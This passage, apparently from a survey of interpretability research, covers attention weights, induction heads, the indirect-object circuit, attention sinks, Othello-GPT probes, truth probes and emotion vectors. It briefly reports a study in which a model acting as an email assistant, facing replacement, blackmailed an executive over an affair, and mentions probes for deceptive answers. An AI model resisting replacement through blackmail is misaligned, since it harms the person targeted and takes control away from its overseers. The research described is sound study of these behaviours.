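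Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to Jain and Wallace that nobody had shown that a network could learn the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had varied the weights independently of the parameters that compute them, and had searched for a new set of weights for each text. An average film review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so it's unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the original one false.

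They then ran four tests of their own. First, they forced all the attention weights to be equal. This barely hurt performance on two news datasets (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so they couldn't use those datasets to settle anything about attention. Second, they retrained the network from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway, and on some texts they varied a lot. Third, they trained whole networks to imitate the original's outputs while using different attention weights. This worked, but the weights couldn't move as far as in Jain and Wallace's search without affecting the outputs.

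In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights carry information that another network can use. They took weights from a trained network and imposed them on a much simpler one that processed each word separately. On film reviews, the simple network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the trained network's weights and only 0.700 with an imitator's weights. They got this result on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, anaemia diagnoses, the imitator's weights did as well as the trained network's.

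So trained attention weights do carry some information about which words are useful for the task. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also confirmed that networks with quite different attention weights can make the same predictions, and they said anyone looking for the one true account of a model's decision should take that seriously. In their view, whether attention weights explain a decision depends on whether an explanation has to be faithful (it describes what the network did) or only plausible (people find it convincing). They compare plausible explanations to the stories people invent to justify their own past actions, which is roughly what Nisbett and Wilson found in their shoppers.

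The networks in that dispute are now out of date, but the distinction has lasted. *ICE* (2026) tests explanations of transformers' answers by changing words in the input, and calls an explanation misleading if it scores below 50 per cent. For GPT-2, attention weights scored 44 per cent on long film reviews and 71 per cent on news articles. For Llama 3.2, the scores ranged from 53 to 86 per cent. On a dataset where people had marked the words that justified each answer, an explanation's agreement with those people did not correlate with its faithfulness in any of the three models compared. At least on that dataset, then, an explanation that highlights the words a person would have chosen is no more likely to be right.

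*ICE* also weakens part of the original case against attention. Most of the misleading explanations it found came from gradients, which often gave the highest importance to small grammatical words at the start of a sentence. If gradients are that unreliable, disagreeing with them is only a mild criticism. (Jain and Wallace had said that their comparison measures weren't ground truth.)

Researchers still use attention weights as a partial explanation, with some checking. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) predicts which laws apply to a court case and offers the most heavily weighted sentences as its explanation, then removes them to see whether the prediction changes. This check is sensible, but it means the weights only select candidate sentences, and the evidence that those sentences explain the prediction comes from removing them.

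### Induction heads

Some attention patterns have led researchers to mechanisms that later passed much harder tests. Elhage and colleagues found the best known of these mechanisms by analyzing the mathematics of two-layer transformers without MLPs. In a text such as "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", certain heads at the second "cat" gave high weight to the first "sat", which made the model more likely to write "sat" again. They named these induction heads, by analogy with inductive reasoning, which infers that what followed last time will follow this time.

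Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by two properties, which they measure on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the probability of that token (copying). Random tokens suit this test because the model can't predict them from word associations learned in training.

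The rule is intuitive, but the network's way of carrying it out is less so. A person repeating a phrase would probably report finding the earlier "cat" and reading on to the next word. In the network, a head in an earlier layer has already copied information about each token to the position after it, so the vector at "sat" includes the information that "cat" came before. The induction head's query matches that information, and the head attends directly to "sat". This takes two heads in different layers, which is why one-layer models don't have induction heads.

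Olsson and colleagues asked whether the same heads explain in-context learning in general, which they define as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than early ones. They analysed 34 transformers during training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when in-context learning also improved abruptly. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the heads could form sooner, the improvement also came sooner. In small models, ablating the heads at test time greatly reduced in-context learning. The researchers call their evidence for the largest models correlational, and their claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models is a hypothesis.

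Later work has extended the causal part to bigger models, on a narrower task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed the induction heads while language models were learning artificial token sequences from their prompts. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads made little difference. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) offer a partial theory of how induction heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, they prove that training in a simplified transformer stays within a 19-dimensional region of parameter space, and find that three of those dimensions account for the appearance of an induction head.

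### The indirect-object circuit

Induction heads carry out a single rule, but in *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small does a whole task: completing sentences like "After Anna and Tom reached the park, Tom handed a ball to" with the indirect object, "Anna". They chose the task partly because a person can do it by following a simple procedure, which is to find the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and give the one that is left. They therefore had a human guess about how the model might do the task before they ran the first experiment. It isn't obvious that people use this procedure themselves, though. Someone explaining the answer might just as well point out that Tom is the giver and wouldn't hand the ball to himself.

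GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of the sentences. To trace how, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a refinement of activation patching they call path patching. They ran the model on a sentence, replaced one head's contribution to a chosen later component with its contribution on a matching sentence that had three unrelated names, and measured how far the preference for the right name fell. After finding a head that mattered, they looked at its attention pattern, guessed its function and tested the guess separately. They identified a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

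| Class of head | What it does in "After Anna and Tom ..., Tom handed a ball to" |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "Tom", attend to the first and record that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "Tom" to the position after it |
| Induction heads | Use that copy to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this information to the last word and steer the name movers away from "Tom" |
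| Name mover heads | Attend to "Anna" from the last word and raise its probability |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to "Anna" and lower its probability |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over if the name movers stop working |

Duplicate token, S-inhibition and name mover heads correspond to the three steps of the procedure. Previous token and induction heads help with the first step. The induction heads here mainly pass on the position of the first "Tom" instead of copying the next token, which surprised Wang and colleagues. The S-inhibition heads use both the position and the name to rule out "Tom", and the position has the larger effect.

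The three-step procedure doesn't require heads that make the right answer less likely, but the model has two. These negative name movers have the same attention pattern as the name movers, but they lower the score of the name they attend to instead of raising it. Wang and colleagues speculate that this is a hedge against confident mistakes. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word, so the penalty for a mistake that leaves "Anna" with 1 per cent is twice the penalty for one that leaves her with 10 per cent (4.6 against 2.3). Heads that reduce the model's confidence would slightly increase the penalty on easy sentences and greatly reduce it on the ones the model gets wrong.

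Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they knocked out all three name movers at once. The preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads had started to do the job. Of the eight heads with the most influence after the knockout, four normally behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two favour the repeated name. Wang and colleagues guess, again without direct evidence, that this redundancy came from the use of dropout in GPT-2's training. Dropout switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

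These odd heads affect how well the human-readable explanation does in tests. With the other heads fixed at their average activity, the full circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. A simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads reproduced the model's behaviour even more closely. But it did worse when Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and compared the damage, because only the model had backup heads to take over. Even the full circuit failed this test when they searched for sets of heads that would expose a difference, and the worst set produced a gap equal to 87 per cent of the original preference. They left the MLPs out of the analysis, although the model can't do the task without them.

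The procedure does predict a mistake that would be odd for a person. If Anna's name also appears twice, dropping the repeated names leaves nobody. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the indirect object, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 per cent of the time, up from less than 1 per cent. An extra mention of the giver caused no such errors. Wang and colleagues admit that somebody could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. The result still confirms that the model relies on counting names more than on who is giving what to whom.

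Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because GPT-2 small gets some sentences wrong (the model got 79.7 per cent right on the paper's own set) and because the results could be compared with an existing account of the circuit.

### Attention sinks

In most large language models, the most common attention pattern is for heads to put most of their weight on the first token, which is usually a marker for the start of the text and has no meaning of its own. Researchers call this an attention sink, and it would be hard to predict from one's own experience. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured the share of heads in the Llama 3.1 models that give the first token more than 80 per cent of their weight on average. It was 46 per cent in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73 per cent in the 70-billion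 model and 78 per cent in the 405-billion model.

The softmax makes every attention head distribute a total weight of one, even when the head has nothing useful to add. In that case, the head can put the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, as in the earlier "Then" example. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) instead treats attention as the limited resource that psychologists describe, and so treats this pattern as waste. It describes a model that puts an average of 46.7 per cent of its attention on the first token as using almost half its reading capacity on a marker.

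Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the first token, whose value vector is the shortest of all. A high weight on the first token effectively turns the head off, because the head then adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

They argue that models need many heads to be off. Every attention layer mixes information between positions, and with enough layers and a long enough text, the vectors at different positions would become too similar to be useful. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other positions if they had removed the start marker. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths. Those trained on 128 tokens at a time had almost no sinks, and sinks became more common as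 the texts got longer. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first position works well as a sink because every later token can attend to it, while it receives nothing from them.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical version of part of this argument. The task is to output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger appears, and zero everywhere else. The paper proves that a one-layer softmax transformer can do this accurately only by putting nearly all its weight on a fixed token whenever there is no trigger. Trained models that replaced the softmax with a function whose weights needn't add up to one did the task equally well and formed no sink.

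Different networks seem to build their attention sinks in different ways. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced how GPT-2 builds its sink, using ten experimental conditions. On average, tokens in the second half of a text placed 56 per cent of their attention weight on the first position. Erasing the first token's identity left this unchanged, but replacing its position vector with the one for the second position cut the figure to under 2 per cent, so the heads respond to the position and not to the word there. The first MLP layer turns the position vector into a few very large numbers, and a constant term in the heads' queries matches them, whatever the text. Other models have sinks despite lacking one or another of these parts, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures must form sinks through different circuits.

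The softmax can't be the whole explanation either. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar concentration on the first token in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no softmax attention. The researchers measured it using weights they derived from the model's equations. Rulli and colleagues found in 2025 that the sink often moves from step to step in language models that write by gradually filling in a whole text. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that this moving sink is consistently the token with the smallest vector, which fits the idea of a head being off. But *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink carries information about the input as a whole and influences the output. A short vector can still contain information, and researchers haven't settled how much.

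### Patterns without interventions

Researchers can still learn a good deal from attention patterns alone. If a head consistently gives a position almost no weight, it copies almost nothing from there, unless the value vector is very large. Researchers can also use patterns to sort heads into likely types, as Wang and colleagues did when they separated duplicate token heads from induction heads by where the heads attend. They may need to compare a pattern with one from an untrained network to tell how much of it comes from training.

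Attention patterns can also count against an intuitive guess, such as the idea that a model uses a forbidden word because it overlooked the "Do not" in its instructions. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found that the share of attention on those two words was 0.006 in both failures and successes. The share on the forbidden word was also almost the same (0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes). This makes inattention to the instruction an unlikely cause, though the figures are averages over heads and could hide a difference in one of them.

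Attention weights can't show what a head does with the token it attends to. In GPT-2 small, the name movers and negative name movers have matching attention patterns but opposite effects. A researcher can discover this without intervening on the model, by working out from its parameters what each head would write, but can't discover it from the patterns alone. A pattern also doesn't show why a head attends where it does. The name movers attend to "Anna" largely because the S-inhibition heads have altered their queries, which Wang and colleagues established by patching those heads and watching attention shift back towards "Tom".

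The backup heads are the hardest case because their most important property isn't visible while the model is working normally. Wang and colleagues had a circuit that matched the attention patterns and made sense as a procedure, and they discovered it was incomplete only when they disabled part of it.

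## Probes for concepts that people have named

An attention pattern shows where a head takes information from, but not what the information is. To find out what the vector at some position contains, researchers usually train a probe on labelled examples, leaving the model itself unchanged. A linear probe takes the activations $h$ at one layer and predicts the label as

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$$

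Each row of $W$ holds the weights for one label, so the score for a label is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$. Training adjusts $W$ until the right labels get high probabilities, and the researchers test the probe on inputs not used in training. They keep the probe this simple because a powerful enough one could work out the answer itself from other information in the activations, and researchers could learn little about the model from its success.

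The researcher's choice of labels limits what a high or low score can show. A high score may only mean that the labels can be predicted from the input alone. A low score shows that no weighted sum recovers those labels, but the network may still hold the same information in another form. The best-documented case of this is a small network trained on the board game Othello.

### Othello-GPT

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can recolour discs on the far side of the board, so a position is hard to track from a list of moves.

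In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves, with no information about the board. The lists came from 20 million games of random legal moves. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Memorising games can't explain this, because a copy trained without any of the games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent on the full range of games.

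To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues labelled every square as black, white or empty, as a spectator would. Linear probes did badly, with error rates of at least 20 per cent at every layer, compared with about 27 per cent on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got down to 1.7 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

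They also showed that the network uses this information. They adjusted the activations step by step until the non-linear probe classified one disc as the other colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it.

This was a puzzle for anyone who thought that networks store features as directions, a view based mostly on intuition about the architecture. Neel Nanda suspected that the network represented something simpler linearly, and that the non-linear probe was calculating the colours from it. Chris Olah had made much the same prediction to Martin Wattenberg, one of the network's creators, who expected the representation to be truly non-linear.

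### From black and white to mine and yours

Nanda arrived at better labels by examining the model's neurons rather than by thinking harder about Othello. While looking for interpretable neurons, Nanda noticed some that were active on every other move. One seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when black was to move, and to the same pattern with the colours swapped when white was to move. Nanda then trained separate linear probes on black's turns and white's turns. Each probe was nearly perfect, and a probe trained on one player's turns worked fairly well on the other's if its output was reversed.

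Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, did the same with networks they trained themselves. The table gives the percentage of squares that linear probes classified correctly.

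| Layer | Black/white/empty (Hazineh and colleagues) | Mine/yours/empty (Hazineh and colleagues) | Mine/yours/empty (Nanda and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 90.8 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

Nanda and colleagues also used steering to test whether the network uses these directions. They added the "mine" direction for a square to the residual stream at every layer, to turn the opponent's disc there into the player's own. Over 1,000 positions, they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move it included and each legal move it missed as an error. Without steering there were 2.72 errors per position. The earlier step-by-step method reduced this to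 0.12, and adding a single vector reduced it to 0.10. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

### Why the first labels failed

For an occupied square, let $s=+1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $s=-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t=+1$ if black is to move and $t=-1$ if white is. The disc's colour, with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, is then the product $st$.

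| Disc belongs to | To move | $s$ | $t$ | Colour $st$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Opponent | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| Player to move | White | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| Opponent | White | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose the activations contain $s$ and $t$ as separate directions. A linear probe can only compute $as+bt+k$ for fixed numbers $a$, $b$ and $k$, and answer "black" when the result is positive. To get both black rows right, it needs $a+b+k>0$ and $-a-b+k>0$, and adding these gives $k>0$. The two white rows require $-a+b+k<0$ and $a-b+k<0$, and adding these gives $k<0$, so no linear probe can get all four rows right. If the four cases are equally common, knowing only $s$ or only $t$ doesn't make either colour more likely, so the trained probe does no better than chance.

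That accounts for the scores as well as the failure. Averaged over a whole game, about half the squares are occupied. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 75 per cent of the time, which is almost exactly what the black/white probes in the table achieved. (Li and colleagues' own linear probes did slightly better, at nearly 80 per cent, so they may have picked up some hints about colour.)

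A hidden layer solves the problem easily. Its units typically apply a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Two such units are enough, because

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-s-t)-1=|s+t|-1=st$$

The non-linear probe could therefore have been multiplying two linear features together, which the network itself did not need to do. If the network had stored colours instead, linear probes for "black" would have worked and those for "mine" would have failed, so the relabelling was a fair test between the two hypotheses.

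Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a way to avoid being misled by respectable-looking scores. A researcher first estimates a floor, which is how well some declared set of simple inputs predicts the label, and a ceiling, which is how well the complete input predicts it. The probe's score $R$ then becomes a share of the gap:

$$U=\frac{R-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

In Othello the moves determine the board, so the ceiling for a probe's accuracy is 100 per cent. If the floor is 75 per cent, the accuracy from knowing only which squares are empty, the black/white probes recover practically none of the gap between floor and ceiling, and the best mine/yours probe recovers 98 per cent of it. Researchers could instead set the floor at 61.8 per cent, the accuracy from always guessing the most likely state of each square at that point in the game. A black/white probe scoring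 75 per cent would then recover about a third of the gap. Garg wants researchers to choose the floor based on the scientific question before they see the scores. That seems right, but it means the researcher's idea of the task shapes the result through both the labels and the baseline.

### A spectator's view and a player's view

The new labels, "my discs" and "your discs", reflect how people think about the game as much as the old ones do, so evidence did not simply replace introspection here. Hazineh and colleagues remark that most people would picture the board in black and white. That is surely how people describe a game they are watching, but somebody playing it also thinks about whose discs are whose, and the rules for a legal move need only that distinction. The Go program AlphaGo Zero had already received its boards in this form in 2017, so the labels weren't new to AI.

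It is hard to imagine being the network, which predicts black's move, then white's, then black's again. The mine/yours code is efficient for such a network because the same neurons can find legal moves for both players. Anyone could have worked this out beforehand from the task, but Li and colleagues didn't, and Nanda did so only after seeing neurons that alternated. Introspection could have produced either set of labels, but it took evidence from the neurons to show which one fit. The result is good evidence against trusting the first human description that comes to mind, but it is not an example of an alien mechanism.

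Other parts of the network fit the player's view too. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's. Hazineh and colleagues classify nearly all the heads in the third and fourth layers as one of these two types. Nanda and colleagues also found that the network represents which discs have just been flipped, a feature they hadn't expected.

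### Boards a probe can read and a network ignores

Hazineh and colleagues trained a network with one layer and one attention head that played legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. Linear probes could read much of the board from one-layer networks, but altering that information had no effect on the predicted moves. In the eight-layer network, alterations worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. The probes were close to their most accurate in the last two layers, but alterations there had no effect, presumably because the network had already used the information.

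Even in the full network, the board is only part of the explanation. From about the thirtieth move on, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares become legal moves as the board fills up, so the network may have a shortcut. But it still uses the board in late positions, where steering worked with an average of 0.112 errors.

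More recently, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested how much of the same network's computation these human terms can describe. They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, using mostly the mine/yours/empty state of the squares. A typical rule might be that a neuron is active when one square is empty, the next is the opponent's and the one beyond is the player's. By their criterion, rules like this described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one of the later layers well. When they switched off the neurons for a particular pattern, the probability of a move fell about twice as far if that pattern made the move legal as it did if a different pattern made it legal. Some of the neurons in that layer that didn't fit a short rule may follow longer rules than the trees allowed, and others may do something that no list of squares captures.

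The probes also treat the board as 192 unrelated facts, three for each of 64 squares. A person would describe it in terms of squares, kinds of disc, and which disc is on which square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built this structure into a probe. It learns one vector for each square, one for each state (mine, yours or empty) and a way of binding them. The probe reached 99 per cent accuracy with just over half as many parameters as the separate linear probes, and the researchers could reconstruct those probes' directions from it. The directions therefore seem to reflect a more organised structure. However, Lee and colleagues chose the probe's structure in advance, so a different one might also fit.

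Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, probed for the rules of the game instead of the state of the board. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones, and could also tell apart illegal moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing and moves out of turn. These categories come from the rule book, but Cao and colleagues also tried a measure that uses no labels for violations, based on how far the activations move between turns. It ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

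Vafa and colleagues found that a version of Othello-GPT trained on real championship games treats the same position differently when it arises from different openings. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones makes most of the games it produces invalid. The original Othello-GPT's clear internal representation of the board may depend on training with 20 million random games, and most subjects people write about have no equivalent data.

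### Looking for truth without labels

Researchers can label every position in an Othello game correctly because the moves determine the board. When they probe a language model for whether it represents a statement as true, they can only label statements whose truth they already know. A probe trained on those labels might learn what people generally believe, which would make it useless in the cases that matter most, where common belief is wrong.

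In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no". They adjusted the activations to remove the average difference between the two kinds of statement, then trained a probe $p$ to minimise

$$\big(p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big)^2+\min\big(p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should if exactly one of the statements is true. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when a misleading prompt made models answer wrongly, which raised hopes of finding out what a model "knows" even when its answers are false.

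Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 why the method can't guarantee this. Their argument has the same form as the one about Othello. Let $c=\pm1$ be the correct answer to a question and $a=\pm1$ the answer in the statement. The statement's truth is the product $ca$, which changes sign when "yes" becomes "no". Now let $h=\pm1$ be any other yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions a banana. The product $ha$ also changes sign when "yes" becomes "no", so a probe for $ha$ meets both of Burns and colleagues' requirements perfectly.

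Which of these a probe learns depends on what is prominent in the activations. When Farquhar and colleagues added one of two irrelevant words to the end of each text, the probe often sorted the texts by that word. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe could pick up that opinion instead of the right answer. The activations here contained too many products, whereas black and white were hard to find in Othello-GPT because its activations lacked one.

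Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected to probes trained with labels as well as those trained without. In 2023 they tested both kinds on simple negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and found that probes that had done well on ordinary statements often performed at or below chance. They also noted that truth correlates with other properties, such as being widely believed, and that consistency can't distinguish truth from these. They still thought the search might succeed, and rejected the argument that a system trained to predict words can't have beliefs, because keeping track of what is true could be a good way to predict what people write.

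In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained much of why truth probes fail on negated statements. They found one direction that separates true from false statements in general, and another that reverses when a statement contains "not". Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and let $n$ be $+1$ for ordinary statements and $-1$ for negated ones. The two directions then carry $\tau$ and $\tau n$. These are identical in training data without negations, so a probe may learn either or a mixture. If it learns an equal mixture, the two signals cancel on negated statements and it does no better than chance. If it learns $\tau n$ alone, it gets every negated statement wrong. Training on both kinds of statement largely fixes this, but researchers had to think of negation to include it.

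Probes have since become useful detectors, within limits. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes that separated honest from deceptive answers well on several tests, but judged them too unreliable for a robust defence. In October 2026, Garg revisited four well-known probing studies, including one about truth, and compared their results with predictions made from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, while the text largely explained others. No probe yet reliably separates what a model represents as true from what it represents as widely believed or as the speaker's opinion.

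### Beliefs and desires as a goal for interpretability

Truth probes look for something like belief. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that interpretability should also cover desire and the other states that people use to explain one another. Philosophers call belief, desire and similar states propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude towards a proposition, something that can be true or false. Chalmers argues that identifying concepts isn't enough. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". And if it represents some group of people as often being refused loans, it matters a great deal whether this is a fact about the world or a goal.

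Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. The entries for a chess move might record the goal of winning, 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move. Existing probes are far from producing one. Each proposition needs a separate probe, so they can't detect propositions that researchers didn't anticipate, and training them requires known answers, which are plentiful in Othello but scarce elsewhere. Goals are even harder to probe for, because nobody has a set of activations correctly labelled with the model's goals.

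Feng and colleagues offered a partial remedy in 2024 that resembles Lee and colleagues' work on squares and discs. They trained probes for names and for countries, and developed a way to detect which name belongs with which country. This let them read off that Greg lives in Italy without a probe for that fact. Chalmers calls the method suggestive but highly regimented.

Another question is what makes an activity pattern represent one thing rather than another. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers use "feature" both for a direction in the activations and for what that direction stands for. Philosophers distinguish the two, calling the first the vehicle and the second the content. Chalmers describes two common ways of determining the content. One looks at what the activity carries information about, as a probe does,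 and the other looks at how the system uses the activity, as steering does. Most researchers would like a pattern to meet both criteria, but the one-layer Othello network shows that a pattern can meet one without the other.

Chalmers uses the example of Othello-GPT and the proposition that there is a black tile on e4. The evidence above suggests that the direction the network uses is closer to "the disc on e4 is mine". Given whose turn it is, the two describe the same board, so a log could record either. If it recorded colors, however, the same activity would appear as "black on e4" at one move and "white on e4" at the next, and a reader would not learn why the network uses the same neurons for both players. Chalmers allows that the log might need new notation for propositions that people have no words for, as some of the concepts researchers have extracted from the chess program AlphaZero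 may require.

Some critics say that AI systems can't have beliefs or desires because they have no minds. Chalmers replies that researchers can define more general attitudes that don't require a mind, and that in this sense even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. Others argue that belief and desire are crude ideas that may not describe people well, let alone machines. Chalmers accepts that the categories may need refining, but expects something like models and goals to remain, because a system with goals will by definition tend to act on them.

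These replies defend the project by lowering the standard for what counts as a belief or goal. If a thermostat qualifies, finding a "goal" in a language model is little evidence that its workings resemble human motivation. Othello-GPT has something like beliefs about the board, but it predicts random legal moves for both sides, so it has no obvious desire for those beliefs to serve. Everyday explanations of action need both beliefs and desires, and researchers can't assume that a network with one will have the other.

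### Emotion words inside Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, took their vocabulary even more directly from human psychology. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate", they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed directions that were prominent in emotionally neutral text. This method doesn't train a classifier, but it depends on labels just as a probe does.

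The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional words. In a prompt where a user says their pain has gone after taking Tylenol, raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers. The main axis of variation among the vectors correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant an emotion is, and the second at 0.66 with ratings of how intense it is. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find these correlations surprising, since the words alone might show the same pattern. The correlations aren't independent evidence of human-like emotion, because both the list of words and the text the model learned from came from people.

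Steering gives stronger evidence. In one test the model chose between pairs of activities, and adding the "blissful" vector while it read about an activity made it choose that activity more often. Adding "hostile" made it choose the activity less often. In another test, an earlier version of the model played an email assistant that discovers it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. It used blackmail in 22 per cent of unsteered runs. Adding "desperate" raised the rate and adding "calm" lowered it, much as people would expect from everyday psychology. But when the researchers strongly suppressed "calm", the model often emailed the whole company about the affair instead of using blackmail. The researchers call these patterns functional emotions, and say the patterns don't imply that the model feels anything.

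Human experience was a poorer guide to how long the states last. People report moods that persist while they talk about something else. The emotion vectors mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, so Sofroniew and colleagues trained another probe to detect a lasting state. They used dialogues in which a character showed an emotion, hid it or talked about something unrelated. With 15 emotions to choose from, the probe was right between 39 and 83 per cent of the time on held-out dialogues, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. Instead of keeping a mood active, the model may use attention to retrieve information from earlier emotional passages when it is needed.

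Sofroniew and colleagues also found a pattern similar to the one in Othello. The model uses one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of the other party. Researchers might have expected one set for the user and another for the assistant. The same two sets worked when the user and the assistant were replaced with two unnamed people. The user's anger therefore lies along one direction during the user's turn and a nearly unrelated one during the assistant's. A single linear probe for "the user is angry" would have to read both directions at once, and would confuse the user's anger with the assistant's.

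## Intervention experiments on planning ahead

When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, they expected it to improvise, leaving the rhyme until the end of the line. Anthropic's summary for general readers described this as writing "word-by-word without much forethought". This guess rests on intuition about the model's architecture. The alternative is that the model, like a human writer, finds the rhyme first. Interventions can help decide between the two, because a model that improvises has no rhyme word in its activity at the start of a line for researchers to suppress.

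### A rabbit at the line break

Asked to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph to trace which features had promoted the word "rabbit". At the newline token between the lines, features for the sound of "grab it" promoted features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these later promoted "rabbit" as the last word. If the model had improvised, features for the rhyme and the meaning would have come together at the end of the second line. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that the researchers were surprised.

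The features are ordinary word features, which are also active when the word appears in a text. They look like a plan only because they are active before the model has written either word. But a feature for rabbits might be active just because the first line mentions a carrot, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened to test whether the model was using it.

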